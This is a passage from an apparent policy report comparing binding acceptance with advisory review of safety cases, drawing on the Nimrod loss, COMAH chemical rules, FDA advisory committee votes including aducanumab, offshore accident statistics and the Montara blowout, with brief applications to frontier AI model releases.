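QinetiQ sent someone to the critical handover meeting without briefing them properly. According to Haddon-Cave, the company asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE's reports. He called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". The Independent also quoted his criticism that QinetiQ had failed to act as MOD's independent "conscience".

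An adviser could have noticed that so many hazards were still open by reading the reports, without any rare expertise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. It is less certain that an adverse opinion from QinetiQ alone would have prevented it, because the MOD team could have overruled QinetiQ. But the team would then have had to consider H73 with a written warning in front of it.

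### Why the adviser signed

Because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, almost everyone involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ also had a commercial reason to be agreeable. David cites passages of Haddon-Cave's report that describe tension between QinetiQ and the MOD team, and how anxious QinetiQ was to stay on good terms and not lose business.

The Register (2007) quoted government auditors' finding that MOD supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition. That figure may exaggerate the pressure on QinetiQ, because much of the money paid for test sites and firing ranges that MOD had little choice but to use, and the Nimrod team could hardly have taken that work away. But the team could probably have chosen another adviser for its next project, and that may have been enough to put pressure on the people working on the contract.

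QinetiQ's job was also badly defined. The MOD team never properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified what it was supposed to do. MOD staff could take its signature to mean that an expert had checked the work, while QinetiQ's staff could think it meant only that they had attended the meetings and raised no objection. The rail regulation addresses this problem by requiring assessors to describe the scope and limits of their work. QinetiQ's representatives might have hesitated to sign if they had first had to write that they had not read the reports.

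Accreditation might have helped less. It can establish that an assessor has qualified engineers and suitable procedures, but it cannot ensure that one of those engineers reads a particular report before a meeting. QinetiQ was also a separate company from both its client and BAE Systems, but being a separate company can achieve little when the adviser wants to please the client.

The organisations involved were short of time and money. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had rushed its work and cut corners. *The Nimrod Review* describes a defence logistics organisation that had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, and whose managers' priorities had shifted from safety towards financial targets. An adviser who objected at the handover meeting would have created more work for everyone there, including the client paying for the advice.

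### What changed afterwards

MOD began to reconsider its use of assessors before Haddon-Cave reported. A working group set up in December 2007 produced a plan in April 2008 that included a review of assessors' roles, funding and appointment. MOD then wrote model terms of reference and arranged for safety managers to share important findings between projects. According to David, by 2012 MOD expected its assessors to ask hard questions and had ended contracts with some it did not consider challenging enough.

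This gives assessors a commercial reason to speak up, which QinetiQ seems to have lacked. The client still has influence, because it decides whether a question is usefully hard or merely annoying. David argues that an assessor acts for potential future victims, but those people have no say in whether MOD renews the contract.

Haddon-Cave noted in a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that MOD had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. MOD created an independent regulator for military aviation, now the Military Aviation Authority, and a system of named duty holders. Haddon-Cave also wanted MOD to write its own safety cases and keep them short. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming that the aircraft was safe, but the name did not catch on.

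The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* still calls for independent assurance. Duty holders may choose who provides it, including someone from another part of the armed forces, as long as that person is not under undue "commercial, peer or rank / status pressures". The mention of rank is sensible because an officer who checks a senior officer's aircraft may want a promotion, even with no contract to lose.

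The Authority now also reviews and formally accepts a report on the safety case before an aircraft becomes active on the military register. Military aviation has therefore moved closer to the offshore arrangement. The Authority is still part of MOD, but the project team does not hire it and cannot replace it.

There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said the new Authority was well on the way to becoming a world-class organisation. But he was not a neutral judge, since he had recommended creating it, and it was only a few years old.

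The Military Aviation Authority's own audits, however, suggested that the first round of reforms had not been enough. They found that staff often had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a safety case, especially when buying new aircraft. Too often the safety case was still a collection of evidence with no clear argument. The Authority commissioned research into the problem. In October 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave reported, the researchers recommended that the Authority review safety cases at important stages of a project and before registration.

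It would be more informative to know how often assessors object, how often project teams overrule them, and which side later turns out to be right. MOD's requirement for written reasons should at least create the records needed to find out.

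## What can review achieve without acceptance?

Reviews that don't end in acceptance differ in what happens when someone ignores them. A British chemical plant can run without any regulator having accepted its safety case, but the authorities can shut it down, and may do so if the company ignores their review. In the United States, a committee of nuclear experts reviews applications to build reactors but cannot stop anyone from building one, and the regulator risks at most criticism if it ignores the committee.

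### Safety reports from chemical sites

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) require a safety report from "upper tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances. HSE usually examines the report jointly with the local environmental regulator. The operator must show that it has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the harm. It must also show that its equipment is safe and reliable enough, that its safety management system is in use, and that it has an emergency plan.

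A COMAH safety report is effectively a safety case. Barrell contrasted safety cases with onshore reports, which only had to give information. That difference ended in 1999, when the first COMAH regulations began to require onshore reports to demonstrate safety. Chemical companies now have to demonstrate safety to authorities that never formally accept the demonstration.

Britton (2003), in *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports*, wrote that the authorities initially sent back up to 30% of safety reports for more work. Too many operators described their precautions and asserted that these were enough, without connecting them to the accidents they were supposed to prevent. Britton, an HSE official, added that this did not make the sites unsafe, but their operators had not shown that they were safe.

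He thought the main benefit came from preparing the report, and gave the example of a steelworks that handled carbide, which can cause explosions when wet. While writing its report, the company noticed that water could collect around the storage silo and that railway wagons were carrying snow into the unloading hall. It planned to rebuild the sloping ground and look for a way to clear the snow off the wagons before they entered. The company didn't need anyone's acceptance to find these problems, but it might not have looked for them if it hadn't had to give the authorities a report. The regulator's own official chose this example, so it can't show how often this happens.

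### Waiting for the conclusions

The operator of a new upper-tier site must submit a report before construction and again before operation. It may not start either stage until the authorities have sent it their conclusions. If they don't respond, the plant cannot operate, and the same is true of an offshore platform. But the conclusions do not have to be favourable, so an operator that receives a critical letter can start up the next day unless the authorities prohibit it.

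The regulators must prohibit operation if the measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". When judging this, they must consider whether the operator has seriously failed to carry out improvements they demanded after an inspection. They may also prohibit operation if the operator has missed a deadline for sending a report or other required information. They have to give reasons for a prohibition, and the operator can appeal to an employment tribunal. For less serious breaches, they can issue an improvement notice or prosecute, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

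An offshore operator with an unconvincing safety case has to wait to operate, even if its platform is safe, because the test for acceptance concerns the safety case. The main test for prohibiting a chemical plant concerns the plant itself, so a company with an unconvincing report can still operate unless the authorities find something seriously wrong with its precautions.

Under the chemical rules, the developer in the invented AI case would have to wait for the regulator's conclusions before its first release. If the regulator wrote that the trial had covered the chat version but not the version with tools, the developer could still release the model unless the regulator found the model's safeguards seriously deficient. That might be hard to establish, because nobody would have tested the version with tools. The European Commission could face the same difficulty, because it can restrict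 AI models that it never had to approve.

The authorities can review a running site's report without interrupting work. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and before any modification that could significantly affect the danger. In *Understanding COMAH*, a guide for operators, HSE promises a response to a revised report within four months, or six if the changes are larger. HSE tries to keep this desk work short so that inspectors can spend more time on site, checking whether the report matches the plant. The first inspection normally takes place six to nine months after the review.

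A chemical inspector may therefore end up knowing more about a plant than an offshore assessor knows about a platform at acceptance. The inspector's report lists the actions the operator must take to comply with the law, and inspectors always check that the operator has taken them. The report may also recommend precautions beyond the legal minimum, but HSE tells operators that it will not check whether they acted on those.

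### Advice on nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act establishes an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which must advise the NRC on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. The committee's duties include reviewing licence applications, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes the committee as independent of the NRC's staff and reporting directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members. Most of its meetings are open, and anyone may ask to speak.

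The committee gives its advice in letters to the Commission, and its reports on licence applications go on the public record. NRC managers usually reply in writing with what they plan to do about each recommendation. The commissioners can still license a reactor that the committee has criticised, but they can't avoid criticism by withholding a new reactor's application from the committee, because the law requires the review.

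That legal protection mattered in May 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14300* (2025). The order tells the NRC to set itself time limits for its decisions: 18 months for applications to build and run new reactors, and one year for requests to extend the life of old ones. It also reduces the committee's staff and functions to the minimum that the law requires. When the committee reviews permits and licences, it must concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

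The NRC reads the law as requiring the committee to review only new reactors and proposed safety standards. The commissioners may refer other work to the committee, so its role in decisions about existing reactors now seems to depend largely on whether they want its opinion. Concentrating on new problems is a sensible use of a few experts' time, provided that someone can recognise which problems are new. Familiarity with a system can make a danger harder to recognise, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft.

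The committee's influence is hard to measure because an applicant may redesign a valve after a difficult public meeting, before the committee has written any advice for the NRC to follow or reject. The influence of advisory committees is easier to study in drug regulation, where they usually vote.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It can first present the evidence to a committee of outside experts and representatives of patients and industry, but it does not have to follow the committee's vote.

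Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that could be compared with a decision. For votes on whether to approve a new drug, the rate of agreement depends on the date of the count.

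| When Daval and colleagues counted | Favourable vote, and the FDA approved the drug | Unfavourable vote, and the FDA had not approved the drug |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
| 30 November 2022, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A year after the vote, the FDA had approved only eight of the drugs that its advisory committees had voted against. It approved more of them later, often after several years. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies may have had better evidence by the time of the late approvals, so many of these approvals may not have overruled the committees.

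The FDA could have removed the doubt by asking the committee again, but it rarely did. It held repeat votes on eight drugs, and the committee changed its vote from no to yes on six of them. The FDA approved all eight. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* suggests that the FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal in order to protect its reputation. That is possible, but the voting records don't establish why the FDA seldom went back.

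The results were rather different in an earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the committee had voted in favour and the FDA was stricter.

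RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported a detail that makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Of the 62 decisions in which the FDA was stricter than its committee, 48 concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those. When the FDA refuses a new product that its committee supported, the refusal often seems to be temporary.

An agreement rate of 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most votes on new drugs were favourable and an FDA that approved everything would have matched 71% of them. The difference in approval rates is more informative, since the FDA eventually approved 97% of drugs after a favourable vote and 33% after an unfavourable one. But this gap does not prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, correctly predicted its decision, or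 sat on a committee the FDA had organised to get the answer it wanted. The committee and the FDA's own scientists also read much of the same evidence, so both should reject a drug that plainly does not work.

These figures probably overstate how often a company would follow advice about its own product. The FDA does not earn money from the drugs it approves, and it must formally decide on each one. An AI developer with a finished model has a lot to lose by waiting.

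### The aducanumab decision

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later the company announced that one of the trials had succeeded. In *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) report that patients on the high dose in that trial got worse by 1.35 points over 18 months on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, compared with 1.74 points on placebo. There was no significant benefit in the other trial. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose, though most of them had no symptoms from it.

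In November 2020 the FDA put these results to its committee. Ten of the 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*, a comparison of Alzheimer's drugs. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, using a procedure called accelerated approval. This allows a drug for a serious disease to qualify by changing something that should predict a benefit to patients, in this case the amount of amyloid in the brain. The FDA switched to this basis for approval after the vote, without having asked the committee whether less amyloid was a good enough sign of benefit.

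There were reasons for the decision. Patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and the FDA required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. A similar antibody, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won approval in July 2023. But aducanumab had also reduced amyloid in the trial that failed, and another antibody had reduced it in trials without helping patients. The committee might well have raised this kind of objection if the FDA had asked it.

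Three committee members resigned. Congress investigated for 18 months and, in its report, called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the FDA for dismissing an unfavourable review by its own statisticians. The approval stood, but few patients received the drug. The Cleveland Clinic, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other health systems declined to offer it. Biogen cut the annual price of $56,000 by nearly half. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. Biogen gave up on aducanumab in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or efficacy, as *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* recounts.

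Hospitals' own doubts about the drug's safety and efficacy also contributed to this outcome, as did the potential cost to Medicare. But the committee had examined the evidence in public and voted ten to none, which must have made it easier to refuse a drug the FDA had approved.

### What makes advice count

Publication let people other than the FDA act on the committee's advice. If the vote had been confidential, a hospital would have known only that the FDA had approved the drug. But publication can make companies less frank. Britton found chemical companies reluctant to estimate how many people an accident might kill, because the figures would go on a public register. It may therefore be better to publish the reviewers' conclusions in full and some of the evidence in summary.

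A duty to answer the advice makes it harder to ignore quietly, though a weak duty may not achieve much. The FDA has to explain in writing why it approved a new drug without consulting a committee. Yet the share of approved new drugs that it had sent to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, a column by an American consumer group. The FDA apparently did not find the explanations very burdensome. The Ministry of Defence asks for more, since someone senior may have to endorse the reasons.

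Advice also counts for more when the decision-maker stands to lose something by ignoring it. The FDA's reputation suffered somewhat after it approved aducanumab against its advisers' recommendation, but most of the expected sales were lost by Biogen, the drug's maker, because hospitals and Medicare could refuse the drug. No insurer or large customer is known to have made its business with DeepMind conditional on the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

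Rejecting advice should not be too difficult for a regulator, because advisers can be wrong. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial. In the same month, another panel voted against a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy because the company had not proved its benefits, according to Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. If the FDA had to obey its advisers, it would have to follow both votes, but if it only had to answer them in public, it could reject the advice on peptides by citing the lack of evidence.

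## Do binding reviews prevent more accidents?

British offshore work is far less deadly than it was before operators needed an accepted safety case. From 1980 to 1987, an average of about 30 in every 100,000 offshore workers died each year, based on figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1988). From 2012 to 2021 there were four deaths, according to HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), or between one and two per 100,000 workers a year.

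It is much harder to say how much the acceptance requirement contributed to this. Companies had to write safety cases, HSE began to review them, and it became illegal to operate without HSE's acceptance, all within about three years. Any of these changes could have saved lives, and so could better equipment or the shock of losing 167 people.

### Deaths and injuries

The two death rates measure slightly different things. The older one divides deaths by the number of people employed, and the newer one by full-time equivalents, each equal to 2,000 hours of work a year. The newer rate also leaves out helicopter flights to and from the platforms.

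Counting workers differently can make an industry look safer. The official death rate fell by almost 80% between 1979 and 1980, but deaths fell by only 60%, from ten to four. The rest of the drop in the rate came from the workforce estimate, which rose from 10,500 to 22,000. Activity had increased, but the government had also started to include groups such as the crews of service vessels.

Hansard (1999) has figures from before and after the law changed. They cover the whole oil and gas extraction industry in Great Britain, including some work on land.

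| Year | Deaths | Major injuries | Progress of the safety case rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 12 | 95 | Cullen reports in November 1990 |
| 1991–92 | 13 | 88 | HSE takes over offshore safety in 1991 |
| 1992–93 | 5 | 82 | Government makes the rules in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | 1 | 58 | Companies submit cases for existing installations by November 1993 |
| 1994–95 | 1 | 42 | HSE has accepted 89 cases by March 1995 |
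| 1995–96 | 5 | 45 | Acceptance becomes compulsory for existing installations after November 1995 |

Major injuries halved between 1992–93 and 1994–95, before HSE could shut an existing platform for lack of an accepted case. If the rules caused the drop, writing the cases and expecting HSE to read them probably did more to prevent injuries than the final decision did. But companies knew the decision was coming, so they may have made repairs early to pass.

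The table is weak evidence for any of this. It gives numbers of injuries, not rates, so a shrinking workforce could produce the same pattern. Deaths vary a lot from year to year, and helicopter crashes account for many of those in the first two rows. One crash at the Brent Spar installation killed six people in 1990 (Hansard, 1991). New reporting rules in 1996 also limit the comparison to a short period, because later injury figures can't be compared with earlier ones.

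Offshore work became safer in other countries too. *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023) reports that deaths from ordinary workplace accidents fell from 3.0 to 0.31 per 100 million hours offshore between 2004 and 2021, among companies in the main international industry association. Norway's last major accident with deaths on an installation was in 1985. Its regulator must consent to certain activities but doesn't accept safety cases as Britain's does. Some of Britain's improvement would therefore probably have happened under another system, although British rules may also have influenced how companies worked abroad.

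### Oil and gas leaks

Leaks are a better guide than deaths to the risk of another Piper Alpha, because they happen often enough to count and a large one can cause an explosion. But nobody can compare leaks before and after the safety case rules. When an MP asked in July 1988 how many gas leaks companies had reported each year since 1979, the minister replied that finding out would cost too much. Bruce's *The Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases (HCR) Database* explains that HSE set up a database after Cullen recommended one.

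The main statistical study, *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, therefore covers only leaks after the change, from 1995 to 2011. Allowing for the age, type and location of installations and the depth of the water, it found that leaks per installation fell by about 3.2% a year. It credited both the companies and the regulator.

Their own results leave room for doubt. When they added the price of oil to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Estimates for individual years show almost no change from 1995 to 2004, then a drop of about 40% by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which looks like a fault in the data.) Rules made in 1992 could take a long time to work, but a delay of more than ten years makes other explanations more likely.

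HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes a separate HSE programme that may explain the fall in leaks, which aimed to reduce major and significant leaks from their 2001/02 level. FABIG's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*, a summary by an industry group that studies fires and explosions, gives the target as a cut from 113 a year to 60. Britain also stopped requiring acceptance of a platform's design in 2006, just as leaks began to fall. That timing supports the claim that removing a binding review made platforms safer at least as well as it supports the opposite claim, though few people would accept the first.

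In more recent figures, major and significant leaks fell from 47 in 2012 to 16 in 2021. Lower production accounts for only part of that drop, because these leaks also fell by about 60% relative to the amount of oil and gas produced. HSE's rate for all leaks was the same in both years, but the 2021 total includes 22 spills of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel, while the 2012 total includes none. Without those spills, the rate for all leaks fell by about a quarter.

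Provisional figures in OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) list 67 leaks in 2025, none of them major, compared with 92 in 2024. The severity labels don't depend only on size. A leak of almost seven tonnes of gas from the Golden Eagle platform counted as minor, while a 50-gram leak from the Magnus platform counted as significant.

An accepted safety case does not guarantee good practice. In 2021, HSE inspectors gave 332 scores for particular aspects of offshore safety, and 26% were poor or worse. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warns that inspectors still find serious failings in isolating equipment from oil and gas before anyone works on it. Poor isolation is one of the main causes of leaks, and it contributed to the first explosion on Piper Alpha.

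### Writing, review and the power to refuse

*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) combines HSE's own records with surveys by researchers at Aberdeen University. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance of their safety cases.

HSE examined the replies for a small number of safety cases. About 10% of the notes led to a tangible improvement, such as new equipment or a significant change in management. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it to send more information. A clearer argument may help the next inspector, but it does not by itself make a fire less likely.

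Some of the physical changes were substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after assessors asked what would happen if the moorings failed. Another added heat protection along the route to its lifeboats. The changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

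These records are the best evidence here that review has an effect, because they connect particular questions to particular changes. But we can't tell from them whether the same questions would have worked as advice. Every company knew that HSE could withhold acceptance, which must have made the mooring lines easier to justify to whoever controlled the budget.

HSE suspected that its indirect influence was at least as large. A company that expects experts to read its safety case has reason to look for problems before they do. One manager told the researchers that the rules had "forced us to go back to first principles". If HSE is right, a review could be valuable even if the assessors found nothing, which would make its benefits very hard to count.

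HSE also compared companies' risk estimates before and after their planned improvements. Across 13 installations, the expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for most of the drop. HSE did not attribute all of it to the safety case rules, since some of the work was also done for commercial reasons.

There is some reason to doubt the estimates. The 13 installations employed about 8% of offshore workers, and if the whole industry had the same average risk, around 50 deaths a year would be expected. Apart from 1988, no year from 1979 to 1990 had more than 14. The gap could be partly because the sample included some unusually old platforms and the estimates allowed for rare disasters. But a company can also report a larger improvement if it starts with a pessimistic estimate.

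The Aberdeen researchers asked managers what had changed their companies' systems for managing safety. Nine of the 21 companies said the new rules had directly influenced them. Of the other 12, ten mainly credited Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate, because companies had learned from the report two years in advance that they would have to write safety cases.

Offshore workers were more enthusiastic. Of the 1,102 who returned a questionnaire, 72% said compulsory acceptance made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

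By the end of 1995, the rules had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion. Few companies could yet put a figure on the financial benefits, though all said there were some. HSE had planned a fuller evaluation after the system had settled down, but this early one has the advantage that it covered the assessors' work while companies were still responding to it.

Hospitals offer a rough test of writing safety cases without a regulator's acceptance. *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* summarizes a review commissioned in 2012 by the Health Foundation, a British charity. It lists potential benefits, such as more structured thinking about risk and better communication between professions, and warns that the wrong people may write the case or that it may become a paper exercise removed from patients. These expectations are sensible, but they are drawn from other industries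 and don't measure how many patients avoided harm.

THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* later examined a programme, run from 2011 to 2016, in which hospital teams made the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the routes that patients take through treatment. The work helped teams notice hazards they had overlooked, but it took a lot of scarce time, and ward staff could not fix some of the hazards. For example, a nurse might find that a handover is dangerous because the ward has too few staff, but have no power to hire more.

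This study comes closest to isolating the effect of writing a safety case, and HSE's records come closest to isolating the effect of having it reviewed. Neither measures the additional effect of making the review binding, and the accident statistics combine all three effects. Comparing offshore platforms with chemical plants would not isolate the effect of binding review either, because offshore crews live beside the hazard and would have a different death rate even under identical rules.

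### The Montara blowout

A binding approval can also fail because the people who grant it don't look closely enough. On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst from a well at the Montara field, off Australia's north-west coast. All 69 workers escaped, but the well leaked for more than ten weeks and the drilling rig caught fire.

The operator, PTTEP Australasia, had suspended work on the well in March. The cement at the bottom should have kept oil and gas in, but it was faulty, and the company failed to recognise this. It had planned to fit two caps as further protection but fitted only one. In August, workers removed that cap to continue drilling, and the well blew out the next morning.

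Australia already required operators to have accepted safety cases for their offshore facilities. But the national safety regulator that accepted them was not responsible for the integrity of wells. A Northern Territory government department that did not specialise in safety was responsible for wells, and it had to approve the company's drilling plans.

David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, led the public inquiry and reported in 2010. He held the company mainly responsible because its practices fell far short of what the industry considered sensible. He also found that the Northern Territory's regulator had done the minimum, had become too comfortable with the company, and had little chance of discovering how badly the company worked. The regulator's officials approved plans without testing them properly.

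The inquiry recommended one national regulator for safety, well integrity and the environment, and the government created NOPSEMA in 2012. Montara shows that a legal power to refuse achieves little if the regulator lacks the expertise or the will to use it. Approval may even have made the company's plan look safer than it was. The case does not show that acceptance is worse than advice, because a careless adviser would have missed the same faults.

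### The dispute over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem begins before anyone reviews the safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead ask how the system could kill someone, so they are more likely to look for a valve that could fail than for another test it passed.

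Leveson also objected that countries were adopting safety cases without good evidence that they worked better than other methods. The offshore statistics available since then don't fully answer her objection, because they show improvement over time but don't compare similar platforms under different rules.

Supporters reply that a good safety case already includes a search for reasons it might be wrong. Independent reviewers can add to that search, since they have less at stake in the conclusion. The Nimrod safety case partly supports both sides. The team that prepared it showed the bias Leveson describes, but a more diligent adviser could have corrected for it.

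Two experienced consultants share some of the concern about paperwork. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) describes offshore safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that are of little use to the people on the platform. Thompson and Taylor blame this partly on the requirement that a case be self-contained, which leads its writers to include enough detail for every specialist at the regulator. They still want to keep safety cases, and say it is widely accepted that writing one during design reduces the risk of a major accident, but they give no figures for the reduction.

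After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, some Americans recommended the British approach. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed it in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), partly because safety cases usually remain between the company and the regulator. Outsiders then cannot check whether a regulator has accepted a poor argument.

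She also doubted that American regulators had the money, expertise and independence to judge such arguments. An inspector with a fixed rule can measure whether a pipe is thick enough, but under a safety case may have to challenge a long argument that a thinner pipe is safe, made by engineers who know the plant much better. Montara is the kind of failure one would expect if she was right.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but does not regulate companies, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour surrounded 19 employees, who all escaped before or soon after it ignited. About 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment, mostly after breathing smoke.

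Chevron's specialists had repeatedly recommended inspecting or replacing pipes of this kind. California's rules required activities such as hazard analysis, but did not clearly require the company to reduce the risks it found. In a 2014 report, the Board recommended that California replace those rules with a safety case system for refineries. Companies would have to show that they had reduced risks as far as practicable, and a well-funded regulator with technical experts would examine their arguments.

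The Board therefore agreed with Steinzor about the danger of a weak regulator, but treated it as a reason to build a stronger one. That is reasonable if a government will pay for the staff. Otherwise, fixed rules may be safer, because they are less demanding for each inspector to enforce. In January 2014, two of the Board's three members had voted to postpone the recommendation for further study.

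California strengthened its refinery rules in 2017 without requiring regulators to accept a safety case. Refineries must now study how their pipes and vessels could deteriorate, and consider removing a hazard before relying on alarms or procedures to control it. These rules address much of what went wrong at Richmond. The Board argued most convincingly for the duty to reduce risk, and a government can impose that duty without making companies wait for a regulator's decision.

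### Can reviewers find the flaws?

Both sides of this dispute assume that a competent reviewer can recognise a bad argument. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell et al., 2006) examined real safety cases, including work on European air traffic control, and found errors in the reasoning, such as leaving out important evidence or drawing a broad conclusion from too few examples. It used these findings to compile a list of common fallacies for authors and reviewers to check against.

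Flaws had evidently survived in documents that organisations were prepared to publish. But a fallacy in a safety case does not mean that the system is dangerous, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. Logical errors are also not necessarily the most important ones to find, since a valid argument about fire pumps is no use if someone has recorded the wrong flow rate.

HSE's 588 notes and the outside review of DeepMind's safety case show that reviewers find problems. Neither can show how many problems the reviewers missed, or whether another team would have found the same ones.

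A regulator could measure fairly directly how much a second review adds. It could put known faults in a copy of an old safety case, give it to several teams that had never seen the case, and count the faults each team found. If most teams missed the same serious fault, a second review would help little. If each team found different faults, two reviews might be much better than one. The regulator could also ask each team whether it would accept the case, because two teams that find the same gap may still disagree about whether it is serious enough to stop a platform from operating.

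## Can acceptance keep up with scarce reviewers and fast change?

Having two teams review every safety case would double the review work for a regulator that may already struggle to staff one team. Under acceptance, the duty holder would also have to wait for both teams to finish.

### How long do reviews take?

Offshore reviews in Britain take three to six months under HSE's timetable.

The offshore regulator has also coped with a large batch of safety cases. Between July 2015 and July 2018, 320 installations moved to new safety cases because the rules had changed. Burger (2019) reported in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* that the regulator charged about £2.6 million for the assessments, or roughly £8,000 per installation. The companies spent about £43 million on the change. Reading a completely new case probably costs more, because the regulator had already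 accepted earlier versions of many of these.

Nuclear reviews take years. A reactor vendor can ask for a Generic Design Assessment before anyone applies to build the reactor on a particular site. ONR examines the design's safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine its environmental effects. ONR's *Active assessments* lists four designs that have completed the whole process and one in its last step.

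| Reactor design | Assessment began | Assessment ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF and Areva's EPR | 2007 | December 2012 | About 5 years |
| Westinghouse's AP1000 | 2007 | March 2017 | About 10 years, including a pause of several years |
| Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor | April 2013 | December 2017 | 4 years 8 months |
| General Nuclear System's HPR1000 | January 2017 | February 2022 | 5 years 1 month |
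| Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor | April 2022 | Expected December 2026 | 4 years 9 months |

The starting months for the Hitachi-GE and General Nuclear System designs come from ONR's pages on those assessments. The Rolls-Royce date is the forecast ONR made at the end of the second step.

A successful assessment ends in a "Design Acceptance Confirmation". This has no binding legal status, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). A power company can apply for a site licence without one, and still needs ONR's permission at each hold point even if the design has one. Vendors ask for the assessment because ONR will not reassess what it has already covered when someone wants to build the reactor, unless the design has changed.

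The figures therefore show how long a well-staffed regulator needs to understand a complicated new machine. ONR's guidance suggests 12 months to agree the scope and learn the design, 12 to look for problems that would rule the design out, and 24 to examine samples of the safety case in detail. The work normally covers 22 subjects, from chemistry to human error. The vendor can cause much of the delay because it is often still writing its documents when the assessment begins.

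### The Building Safety Regulator

ONR assesses only a few reactor designs at a time. The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) receives dozens of applications a week, so it is a better guide to how binding approval works under a heavy caseload.

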